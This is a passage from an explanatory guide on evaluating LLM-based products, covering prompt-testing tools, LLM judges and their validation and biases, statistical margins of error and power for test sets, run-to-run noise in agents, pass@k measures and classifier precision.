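2. The user explains what is wrong with a response, either in their own words or by choosing a suggested reason.
3. It generates three similar inputs to test whether the explanation applies more widely.
4. It suggests a change to the prompt, which the user can edit or reject.
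5. It adds the new cases to the test set and runs the revised prompt on the whole set. An LLM judge gives provisional marks, which the user can correct.

Sixteen university students used the tool to write prompts for moderating campus forum comments or restaurant reviews. Each also did a similar task with a simpler version that didn't generate test cases or suggestions. They had up to ten minutes for each task. Their test sets averaged 14.2 cases with the full tool and 7.9 with the simpler version. About 52% of the cases written with the full tool exposed a failure, compared with 27% for the simpler version. The researchers then ran the finished prompts on 20 real comments that the students had labelled. The average F1 score was 0.69 for prompts written with the full tool and 0.56 for those written with the simpler version.

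The full tool also suggested wording for the prompts, so it's unclear from the study how much of the gain came from the larger test sets. A separate experiment with simulated users gives some evidence that the explanations and similar cases help. One round of the loop raised accuracy from 40% to 50% with them, but only to 43% without them. Over eight rounds, accuracy rose from 41% to 59%, with more than half of the gain in the first round. An accuracy of 59% is still poor, since a coin toss would average 50%, but the model was a small one from 2025 and 8 of the 20 comments were deliberately borderline.

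The study is evidence that one person can use the loop to quickly improve a rough moderation prompt. It did not test professional teams, months of use or open-ended tasks such as summarising. Some students found the generated examples too similar, so the loop may need real messages to keep finding new failures. Because a team edits its prompt to pass the growing set, it should keep some cases aside for a final check, as the researchers did.

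### The case against ready-made metrics

Many evaluation products offer ready-made scores for qualities such as helpfulness or coherence. Husain and Shankar call these scores misleading, because a product can score well on them and still fail its users. An estate agent's assistant, for example, may be polite and coherent while offering viewings at unavailable times. LangWatch, although it sells evaluation tools, agrees in *Are evals dead?* and adds that model makers have already optimised their models for such qualities. A team also learns little from a generic score about what to fix, which makes the results-actionability gap worse.

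The main reply is that a poor measure of quality can still help a team pick out unusual traces for a person to read. Husain and Shankar accept that experienced teams can use generic scores this way. They also accept measures of text similarity for testing search, where part of the system's job is to find text with a similar meaning.

Ng observes in *We iterate on models. We can iterate on evals, too* that many teams put off automatic evaluation because they expect a large initial investment, and encourages them to start with quick, incomplete tests. This is a good argument for rough tests, but even a rough test can be specific to the product. Checking whether a reply answers every question takes little more work than scoring its helpfulness, and a failure points to something the team can change.

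A team that has done error analysis can also check whether a ready-made metric is useful. In the worked example, the team would compare the metric's scores for the 38 failing traces with its scores for the 62 acceptable ones. If the failing traces don't score lower, the metric isn't detecting the failures the specialist found.

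## Can one model grade another, and how is the grader checked?

A language model can grade another model's output well enough to be useful, but its accuracy varies with the criterion, the judge model and the outputs being graded. A team therefore has to compare the judge's grades with human grades on its own data before trusting the scores. The support product in the worked example sometimes ignores the second of two questions. A simple program can't tell whether a reply answers everything the user asked, and the specialist can't read every reply, so the company builds an LLM judge.

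### Building the judge

A judge is usually a prompt that asks a model for a verdict on an output, given a criterion and some graded examples. hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* recommends starting with an expert's review, as in error analysis, except that the expert also marks each output pass or fail and writes a critique. Once the team has fixed the obvious faults, it puts its guidelines and some of the critiques into the judge's prompt. It then compares the judge's verdicts with the expert's and revises the prompt until the two agree well enough. Honeycomb, whose product turns plain-language requests into queries, gave its judge a description of the query language, guidelines, and example queries with an expert's critiques.

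The support company's criterion could be "The reply answers every question in the message." The guidelines have to specify how to grade ambiguous cases, such as a reply that answers one of two questions and passes the other to a colleague.

Many teams give each judge a single criterion, so that a failure has one meaning and the team can check each judge separately. There is little evidence that this makes verdicts more accurate. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges with people on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, using five criteria. Asking about each criterion in a separate call made little difference on average, and it made every judge worse when the prompt also asked for explanations. One call that returns a separate verdict for each criterion may therefore work just as well.

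#### Pass or fail, or a graded scale

The main argument for grading pass or fail is that nobody can say what separates a 3 from a 4, so graders use the numbers differently and the team doesn't know how to act on them. Models also use the numbers differently. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors, then score and rank all the answers. A low score from GPT-5.6 Terra did not mean a poor answer, since it scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers.

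The argument for a scale is that a pass-or-fail grade discards information. If a message asks three questions, a reply that answers none and a reply that answers two both fail, so an improvement may not change the pass rate. A team can recover much of this information by splitting a broad quality into several pass-or-fail criteria and reporting the share that each output meets. HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chat assistants, does this with 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. A scale is easier to defend if each level has a written description and experts agree on which level an output belongs to.

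The judge should also be able to answer "unknown". If the user's second question is in a screenshot that the judge can't see, a judge that has to choose a verdict will guess, but if it can answer "unknown", the team can send the reply to a person. The team should report how often the judge answers "unknown" and include those cases when it measures the judge. Otherwise, a judge that skips the hard cases will look better than it is. Mikhailov and colleagues count a missing verdict as an error.

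#### Keeping the labels apart

The company needs three separate sets of labelled replies: a few to put in the prompt as examples, a development set for finding and correcting the judge's mistakes, and a test set held back to measure the finished judge. Each revision of the prompt fits the judge more closely to the development replies, so its agreement with the labels on those replies overstates how well it will do on new ones. If the company revises the prompt after seeing the test results, it needs a new test set.

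The labels can also change. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) named this problem criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading helps them work out their criteria, and some criteria depend on the particular outputs they have seen. A specialist may pass replies that contain only a link, then decide after 50 replies that a bare link isn't an answer. The early labels then follow a different rule from the later ones, and the judge can't match both. The specialist should regrade the early replies before anyone measures the judge, and again if the rule changes later.

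### Comparing the judge with people

Suppose the specialist grades a test set of 200 replies to messages with more than one question. The counts are invented:

| Specialist's verdict | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Fail | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

Two rates describe the judge's errors:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good replies that the judge passes: 152 / 160 = 95%.
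- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad replies that it fails: 28 / 40 = 70%.

The judge and the specialist agree on 180 of the 200 replies, or 90%. But the company built the judge to find bad replies, and it misses 30% of them.

Cohen's kappa adjusts the agreement for chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected if the two gave their verdicts independently, each at their usual pass rate. The specialist passes 80% of replies and the judge 82%, so by chance both would pass a reply 0.80 × 0.82 = 65.6% of the time and both would fail it 0.20 × 0.18 = 3.6% of the time. Adding these gives C = 0.692, so κ = (0.900 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) ≈ 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

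Raw agreement is most misleading when nearly all outputs are good. If 95% of replies were good, a useless judge that passed everything would agree with the specialist 95% of the time. The company's judge, with the same TPR and TNR as before, would agree only 94% of the time. Kappa would be 0 for the useless judge and about 0.50 for the company's, which is the correct ranking. But kappa also depends on the share of good replies, so the company's judge would drop from 0.68 to 0.50 with the same error rates. A team should therefore report the TPR and TNR as well.

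This happens with real data too. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched people's preferences 68.8% of the time, while always giving the most common label would have matched them 66.0% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, GPT-4o agreed with the labels 67% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.31. On MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, the gap between agreement and kappa was larger, at 34 to 41 points. Part of that gap arises because the study's agreement figure excludes cases that people called a tie.

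A judge's rank on one benchmark may also be a poor predictor of how well it grades elsewhere. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. No single kappa is good enough for every purpose, so it helps to compare the judge's kappa with the kappa between two specialists who grade the same replies separately. A judge can't be expected to agree with one specialist much more than the other specialist does.

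### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose the judge now grades 1,000 new replies and passes 80% of them. Some of the passes and some of the failures are mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts a 1978 method for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

Let p be the true pass rate and q the rate the judge reports. The judge passes a share TPR of the good replies and a share 1 − TNR of the bad ones:

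q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

q = p × (TPR + TNR − 1) + 1 − TNR

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

If q = 0.80, TPR = 0.95 and TNR = 0.70, then p = 0.50 / 0.65 ≈ 0.77. The judge's pass rate is about three points too high.

With these rates, the judge overstates the pass rate when the true rate is below about 86% and understates it when the true rate is higher. A true gain of ten points raises the reported rate by only 6.5 points, so improvements also look smaller than they are.

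#### How certain is the corrected rate?

The correction uses estimates of the TPR and TNR, which have errors of their own. Lee and colleagues combine the three sources of uncertainty in one standard error:

SE = √[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Here n is the number of replies that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good replies in the labelled test set. For the support company, n = 1,000, m₀ = 40 and m₁ = 160.

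If the company ignored the judge's errors, it would report 80% with a 95% interval of 2.5 points either way. Correcting for known error rates widens the margin to 3.8 points, because the formula divides by 0.65. Including the uncertainty in the two rates widens it to about 7.5 points, so the true pass rate is plausibly between 69% and 84%. Grading more replies with the judge would barely narrow that range, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

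The specialist could instead grade 200 of the new replies directly, without a judge, which would give a margin of about six points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in real data. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of seven judges gave a more precise estimate than using the same number of labels for direct grading. GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise estimate on an easier benchmark. If the TPR and TNR are equal, both have to exceed about 85% before a judge can be more precise than direct grading, even with unlimited outputs to grade.

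A judge is more useful when the company can reuse the specialist's labels. The judge can then grade new replies every week without a new set of labels. It can also grade far more output than people could read, as LinkedIn's calibrated judge does, and pick out individual replies for a person to inspect. The correction still works if the pass rate changes from week to week, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

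That assumption is most likely to fail when comparing two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. A correction that used separate labels for each model found the right winner but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

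If the support company is choosing between two models, the specialist should therefore label replies from both. Fiedler also recommends reporting the correction method, the size of the labelled set, and the judge's error rates with their intervals. If TPR + TNR − 1 is close to zero, the judge barely distinguishes good outputs from bad, and the team should find a better judge before trying to correct the scores.

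### Measured biases

Some of a judge's errors follow a pattern, so they can favour one version of a product over another even when the judge is right most of the time.

When a judge compares two responses, their order can affect its choice. Norman and colleagues showed each judge pairs of responses in both orders and measured how far the share of times it chose the first response was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Qwen almost always gave the same verdict when it graded the same pairs again, so a judge's verdicts can be consistent without being correct.

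*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five models from 2024 and 2025. The test gave each judge two identical responses, which are easy to call a tie, so it may miss bias that appears when responses differ. The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. A judge that grades one response at a time doesn't have this problem.

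Model graders often give longer answers higher scores, but longer answers may also contain more useful information. Soumik tested the effect of length alone by padding answers to nearly three times their length without improving them. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini 2.5 models tended to choose the padded version, GPT-4o had almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. Mikhailov and colleagues found that ten of their 12 model judges chose the longer response more often than people did.

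Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges, but they tested only one prompt on one benchmark and warn against generalising. The newest models may still favour longer answers. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.3 places in a ranking of eight, although completeness was one of the grading criteria, so longer answers may have deserved some of that gain.

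Formatting had a larger effect than length for all of Soumik's judges except Llama 3.3, for which the two effects were about equal. Four of the five judges, all but GPT-4o, strongly favoured answers with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. A team that changes its product's formatting could therefore see its scores rise without any improvement in the answers.

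**A model's own output.** All eight judges in the study by Ansari and colleagues ranked their own answers higher than the other seven judges ranked the same answers. The average difference was 1.22 places out of eight, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges didn't know which model had written each answer, and naming the models slightly reduced the effect, so the cause is more likely to be a shared style or idea of a good answer than recognizing a name. The doctors' review was still incomplete, so the study shows that the judges disagree in a consistent direction, but not which is closest to expert opinion.

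*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided that problem by using criteria that software can check, such as whether a response contains commas or whether code passes a test. On the coding tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. Such errors were uncommon, since 97% of all its verdicts were correct. On the instruction-following tasks, only two of 12 judges clearly favoured their own output.

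The bias doesn't appear everywhere. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was no more generous overall to its own tool calls than to those of other models, although it overrated its accuracy in ordering the calls. For the support company, the bias matters most when it uses a judge to choose between vendors. If it is comparing two prompts for the same model, the judge's preference for that model is likely to affect both scores similarly.

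#### What reduces the biases

Using several judges from different companies sometimes helps. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference but didn't remove it. Mikhailov and colleagues found that no vote they tried beat the best single judge. A better prompt can help more. Soumik asked judges to score several criteria and reason step by step, then ran each comparison in both orders. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance.

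A judge's explanation doesn't show whether its verdict is right. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges' explanations could support verdicts that people disagreed with. An explanation can still help a developer see which part of the criterion the judge misapplied.

### Judges that look for evidence

The conversation sometimes doesn't contain enough information for a judge to grade a reply. If the reply says "A technician will visit on Tuesday", for example, a judge that can search the booking system can check whether anyone approved the visit.

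*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes many judges of this kind, which are themselves agents. Some collect evidence by opening files, running code, taking screenshots or browsing the web. Others pick out claims and check them with a search engine, a Python interpreter or a theorem prover. Tools are most useful when the judge has to decide what to check. If every approved visit has an entry in one database, ordinary code can look up the entry more reliably than a judge can, and with less compute.

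A larger step is to have an agent design the evaluation too. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, asked coding assistants to write evaluations for 20 agents, including a trip planner and a medical document processor. Without special guidance, the assistants produced more than 12 metrics per agent and often measured response times or token counts instead of success. Some wrote a sensible plan for judging meaning, but their code only counted keywords.

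The researchers then built EvalAgent, which gives the assistant instructions for designing evaluations, reusable code and current software documentation. They counted an evaluation as successful if it ran the first time and gave meaningful results. The success rate was 17.5% for an unguided assistant and 65% for EvalAgent, so about a third of EvalAgent's evaluations still needed repair before use. When the researchers removed the added guidance, EvalAgent's success rate fell to 30%.

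Zhou and colleagues compared the evaluations using a judge that could open the files, read the plans and inspect the code. It agreed with a majority of three experts on the overall winner in 39 of 40 cases, but on only 75% of the 200 judgments about particular qualities. On the quality of the plans, it agreed with them half the time.

The 39 of 40 result is less impressive than it looks, for the same reason that raw agreement misleads when most replies are good. The experts preferred EvalAgent's work in 79.5% of their comparisons, so a judge that always chose EvalAgent would have matched about 80% of their individual judgments, slightly more than the real judge did. A better test would include more cases in which the experts preferred the other evaluation.

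## How many test cases and repeated runs are enough?

The number of test cases a team needs depends on how small a change it wants to detect. Forty can be enough to detect a change that fixes a fifth of them, but reliably detecting a gain of four percentage points can take close to a thousand. Running each case several times helps when a system often passes a case on one attempt and fails it on the next, as agents do.

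### The margin of error of a pass rate

Suppose the support company's reply system passes 80% of 200 test cases. Another 200 messages of the same kind would give a slightly different result, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation:

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

For a pass rate p of 0.80 and n = 200 cases, the standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 5.5 points, so the true pass rate is plausibly between 74.5% and 85.5%, before any correction for a judge's errors. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases.

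Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this long-established formula and related methods to model evaluations because developers usually reported scores without a margin of error. Miller treats the test cases as a random sample from a much larger set, so the interval applies only to inputs like the ones the team sampled. If all 200 messages were complaints, the interval would be a poor guide to scores on ordinary messages.

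The formula also fails near 0% and 100%. If a system passes all 20 cases in a regression suite, the formula gives a standard error of zero. But a system that fails 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Suppose the company tests versions A and B of its system on the same 200 messages, with these invented results:

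| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 143 | 12 | 155 |
| A fails | 22 | 23 | 45 |
| Total | 165 | 35 | 200 |

B leads by 10 messages, or 5 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of messages, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.8² + 2.8²) ≈ 4.0 points, taking 80% as the typical pass rate. But both versions got the same result on 166 of the messages, so only the other 34 favour one version over the other. A paired comparison takes account of this. If A alone passes a cases and B alone passes b:

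SE = √[a + b − (a − b)² / n] / n

With a = 12 and b = 22, the standard error is √33.5 / 200, or about 2.9 points. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from −0.7 to 10.7 points, compared with −2.8 to 12.8 for the unpaired calculation. Even the narrower interval includes zero, so B's lead could be due to chance. McNemar's exact test, which treats the 34 messages on which the versions differed as coin tosses, leads to the same conclusion. Two equally good versions would split them at least as unevenly as 12 to 22 about 12% of the time.

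Pairing works because messages that are hard for one version are usually hard for the other. Pairing costs nothing extra, but the company has to keep the result for each message as well as the total.

Even a small test set can detect a large change. If a new prompt fixes eight of 40 cases and breaks none, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result less than 1% of the time.

### Related cases

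These formulas assume that the cases are independent, but in many test sets they aren't. A company might take four messages from each of 50 conversations, or ask a model to write several variations of each real failure. If the system misunderstands one case in a group, it will probably misunderstand the others.

Miller measured the effect using Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large. The standard error almost doubled on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. It grew by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

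For groups of equal size, multiplying the standard error by √[1 + (m − 1)r] gives a useful approximation, where m is the number of cases in each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. With four messages per conversation and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error grows by a factor of about 1.6. The 200 messages then provide as much information as 80 unrelated ones, and the margin of error rises from 5.5 points to 8.8. Adding conversations would reduce the margin more than adding messages from the same 50 conversations. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles both paired and grouped results.

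### The smallest change a test can detect

A team can work out in advance whether a test is large enough by calculating its minimum detectable effect (MDE), the smallest true difference that the test would detect with a chosen probability, usually 80%.

The MDE is larger than the margin of error. In the company's paired test, B's lead has to exceed about 5.7 points to be statistically significant. If B's true lead were exactly 5.7 points, chance would put the measured lead below that threshold half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true lead has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 8.1 points. Miller gives a general formula, which with the usual settings is:

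MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[(V + R₁/K₁ + R₂/K₂) / n]

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance of detection. V measures how much the true difference between the two versions varies from case to case. R₁ and R₂ measure how much each version's results vary across repeated runs of the same case, and K₁ and K₂ are the number of times each version runs each case.

If each version runs once, V + R₁ + R₂ is close to d, the share of cases on which the two versions get different results. The formula then simplifies to 2.8 × √(d / n). The company's versions disagreed on 17% of messages, which gives:

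| Test cases | Margin of error for an 80% pass rate (points) | MDE when versions disagree on 17% of cases (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 | 16.3 |
| 100 | 7.8 | 11.6 |
| 200 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| 500 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 2,000 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The company would therefore need more than 500 messages to reliably detect a true gain of 5 points. Cheaper grading can make samples of this size affordable. Pinterest, for example, used language models to label search results and could then detect much smaller changes.

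Coding benchmarks often have too few tasks to establish the differences people read into them. In the harness study by Liu and Han, two runs on the 45 hard tasks disagreed on about six tasks. Even if all six had favoured the same harness, the result would have been barely significant. A comparison on those 45 tasks would miss a true difference of 13 points about half the time, while the larger set of 445 tasks could reliably detect a difference of about 5 points. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 tasks in Anthropic's own agent software and in a neutral harness. Anthropic's software scored 1.25 points lower, with an interval from −10.0 to +7.5. This doesn't show that the two are equally good, because either could still be several points better.

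A team doesn't always need a statistically significant result to act. If version B costs no more than A and is easy to withdraw, the team can reasonably choose B based on a 5-point lead that might be due to chance. It should wait for better evidence if B costs more, or if the team plans to tell customers that B is more accurate.

### Testing many variants

Suppose a team compares ten new prompts with its current one, and none of them is better or worse. If the ten comparisons were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one looked significantly different at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The real chance is somewhat lower because all ten share the same baseline.

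Holm's method corrects for this. The team sorts the p-values, each of which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if there were no true difference. With ten comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. The stricter first threshold makes small gains harder to detect, raising the company's MDE from about 8 points to nearly 11.

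The winner's score is also likely to be too high. If ten equally good prompts have independent errors of about 2 points each, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average. The team should therefore run the winner on new cases before reporting its score.

Looking for patterns in subgroups creates the same problem. In Arjmandi's test, Anthropic's software was 9.0 points behind on 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points ahead on 19 programming-contest tasks. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.003), but Arjmandi chose the groups after seeing the data and says a new study has to confirm the result.

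Tests need repeating even when the results are corrected for multiple comparisons. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in three harnesses on their larger task set. In the first run, all three scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, two of them differed by 3.4 points, which was significant even after Holm's correction. Over both runs combined, the gap between those two was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

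### Noise between cases and noise between runs

A score varies because a different set of cases might be easier or harder, and because the system might answer the same case differently on another run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates these two sources of variation and shows that their variances add up to the total variance.

Adding test cases reduces both the noise between runs and the noise from the choice of cases, while repeating cases reduces only the first. So for a fixed number of attempts, new cases give a more precise average than repeats of old ones. Repeats make sense when good cases are scarce, as they are for teams that spend months labelling data.

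Repeated runs help only up to a limit. In an example from Miller, pass probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across cases. Two runs per case reduce the variance of the score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. In a related example with 198 cases, going from one run per case to ten lowers the MDE from 13.2 points to 7.5, while unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6.

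The testing company Artificial Analysis uses three attempts per task. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the three parts of the index have between 66 and 132 tasks. On the smallest part, assuming the same even spread of difficulty, making three attempts instead of one would reduce the margin of error around a score of 50% from about 12 points to 9.

Repeats are more valuable in paired comparisons. Wang studied more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that paired comparisons usually had more noise between runs than between cases. The same cases tend to be hard for different models, so pairing removes much of the noise between cases but none of the noise between runs. HumanEval, for example, has 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, their scores have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing or repeats.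 Either method alone lowers that to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so the pattern may not hold for qualities such as tone.

#### How much agents vary

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much coding agents' scores vary between runs. The study ran 12 combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repository tasks. Each combination's best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. At the typical level of variation, detecting a 2-point improvement would take nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement would take 36.

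Those figures include only the noise between runs. Thirty-six runs could show that one agent is better on these 500 tasks, but that agent might not be better on a company's own repository.

Small differences early in a run can change the result. In one example, two runs of the same agent began with 93 identical tokens. One then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

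Both runs used a temperature of zero, a setting meant to make a model always choose its most likely next token. Runs still differ in practice, partly because of rounding differences in the hardware. A temperature of zero can also change how well the model works. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero in the same harness. Miller adds that a lower temperature can turn noise between runs into noise between cases, which repeated runs can't reduce. Teams should therefore test with the settings they use in the product.

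An LLM judge adds another source of variation, because a different judge model or a reworded prompt might give different verdicts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, in applications to safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small because they left out this variation. Grading more outputs with the same judge and prompt narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the judge's error.

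### One success or success every time

Repeated trials also show how consistent a system is, which practitioners describe with two measures:

- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds.
- pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed.

If an agent succeeds 75% of the time on a task, three attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.25³) and a 42% chance of three successes (0.75³).

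In practice, a team has to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of trials. Suppose an agent succeeds in seven of ten trials. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten, of which 35 contain only successes and one contains only failures. The estimate of pass^3 is therefore 35/120, or 29%, and the estimate of pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. The general formulas for c successes in m trials are:

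pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. The team calculates both measures for each task, then averages each measure across tasks.

You can't calculate pass@k or pass^k from the average pass rate alone. An agent that averages 75% might succeed three times out of four on every task, or it might always solve three-quarters of the tasks and never solve the rest. In the second case, pass@k and pass^k are both 75%, however many attempts it makes. Real agents are somewhere in between. In one of the harnesses that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview solved 34% of tasks on an average attempt, 53% at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and 16% all five times (pass^5). If every task had been equally hard for it, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 would have been 0.5%.

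Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for products that users expect to work every time. Pass@k is meaningful only if someone or something can recognise the successful attempt. A coding agent can write five fixes and use the repository's tests to choose one, but if the tests miss a fault, pass@5 overstates what the user gets. Customers of the support company see only one reply to each message, so pass@k would be misleading there. The company could use pass^k to check that the system never promises an unapproved visit, however often people ask. For the ticket sorter, which handles each ticket once, the ordinary pass rate is the right measure.

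### When the computer affects the score

Coding agents install packages, compile code and run tests, so their results depend partly on the computer they run on. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allocations of computing resources for *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). Scores differed by 6 points between the smallest and largest allocations (p < 0.01), which is more than the gap between many leading models.

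With strict resource limits, about 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Raising the limits to as much as three times each task's specification mainly prevented these failures. Raising them further helped agents solve tasks they could not have solved before, which made the benchmark easier.

Strict memory limits cause failures because agents use memory unevenly. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured coding agents on 144 tasks and found that memory use could briefly reach 15.4 times its average when an agent called a tool. Memory use also varied by a factor of 1.8 between runs of the same task, so one run may stay within a limit that the next exceeds.

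More cases or runs won't remove this effect. It mostly cancels out when a team tests two versions on identical machines, but it can distort comparisons between the team's own result and a vendor's published score. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the resource settings are known to match. It also recommends giving each task a guaranteed resource allocation and a higher limit at which the system stops the task. The allocation and the limit should be close enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench, that meant a limit of about three times the guaranteed amount.

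Terminal-Bench 4.0 used this method to reset its resources and gave every task an eight-hour time limit. Under its new version numbering, a change in the first number means that the tasks or resources have changed, so users have to run the agents again. A change in the second number means that only the grading has changed, so users can regrade the work they already have.

Time limits can cut off successful runs too. Of the 81 runs that Arjmandi cancelled at the time limit, 22 had already produced a fix that passed the tests. A team should decide before testing how to count such runs. Liu and Han graded runs that reached a limit like any others, and most of these runs failed. However, they excluded runs lost to infrastructure faults. Such exclusions can raise the score if the hardest tasks also need the most memory, so the team should report how many runs it excluded.

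## How is a classifier that labels millions of items evaluated?

A team has to count the classifier's errors separately for each class, because overall accuracy barely reflects errors on a class that makes up one item in 200. It also has to choose carefully which items people label, since a random sample contains few items from rare classes. LinkedIn and Pinterest get far more labels by training small models to imitate human grades. These models are cheap enough to run every day, but their labels can be misleading when the product was trained on the same grades.

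### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose the support company screens a million messages for reports of a security breach, and 0.5% of the messages contain one. Its classifier flags 90% of those messages (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the others (its false positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach report | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Other message | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
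| Total | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier is 99% accurate, but its precision is only 31% (4,500 / 14,450), which means more than two-thirds of the messages it flags are false alarms. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate.

Precision depends on how common the class is. If s is the share of breach reports, R the recall and F the false positive rate:

precision = s × R / [s × R + (1 − s) × F]

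On a test set in which half the messages are breach reports, the same classifier would have 99% precision. A team that adds rare cases to its test set therefore has to recalculate precision using those cases' share of live traffic. To reach 90% precision on the million messages without losing recall, the company would have to cut its false positive rate from 1% to 0.05%.

### Setting the threshold

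Most classifiers produce a score, and the team chooses the threshold above which an item counts as positive. Suppose a higher threshold lowers the false positive rate to 0.1% and recall to 70%. Precision rises to 78%, but the classifier now misses 1,500 breach reports instead of 500.

The better threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The higher threshold avoids 8,955 false alarms but misses 1,000 more reports, so the lower one is better if a missed report does more harm than about nine false alarms. If an analyst can dismiss a false alarm in two minutes, nine of them take 18 minutes, which is little time to spend to catch a breach.

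When the score is a reliable probability, the team can calculate the threshold directly. If a missed report costs M and a false alarm costs A, flagging a message with probability p is worthwhile when p × M > (1 − p) × A, which means:

p > A / (M + A)

If missing a report is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should flag every message that has more than about a 2% probability of being a report.

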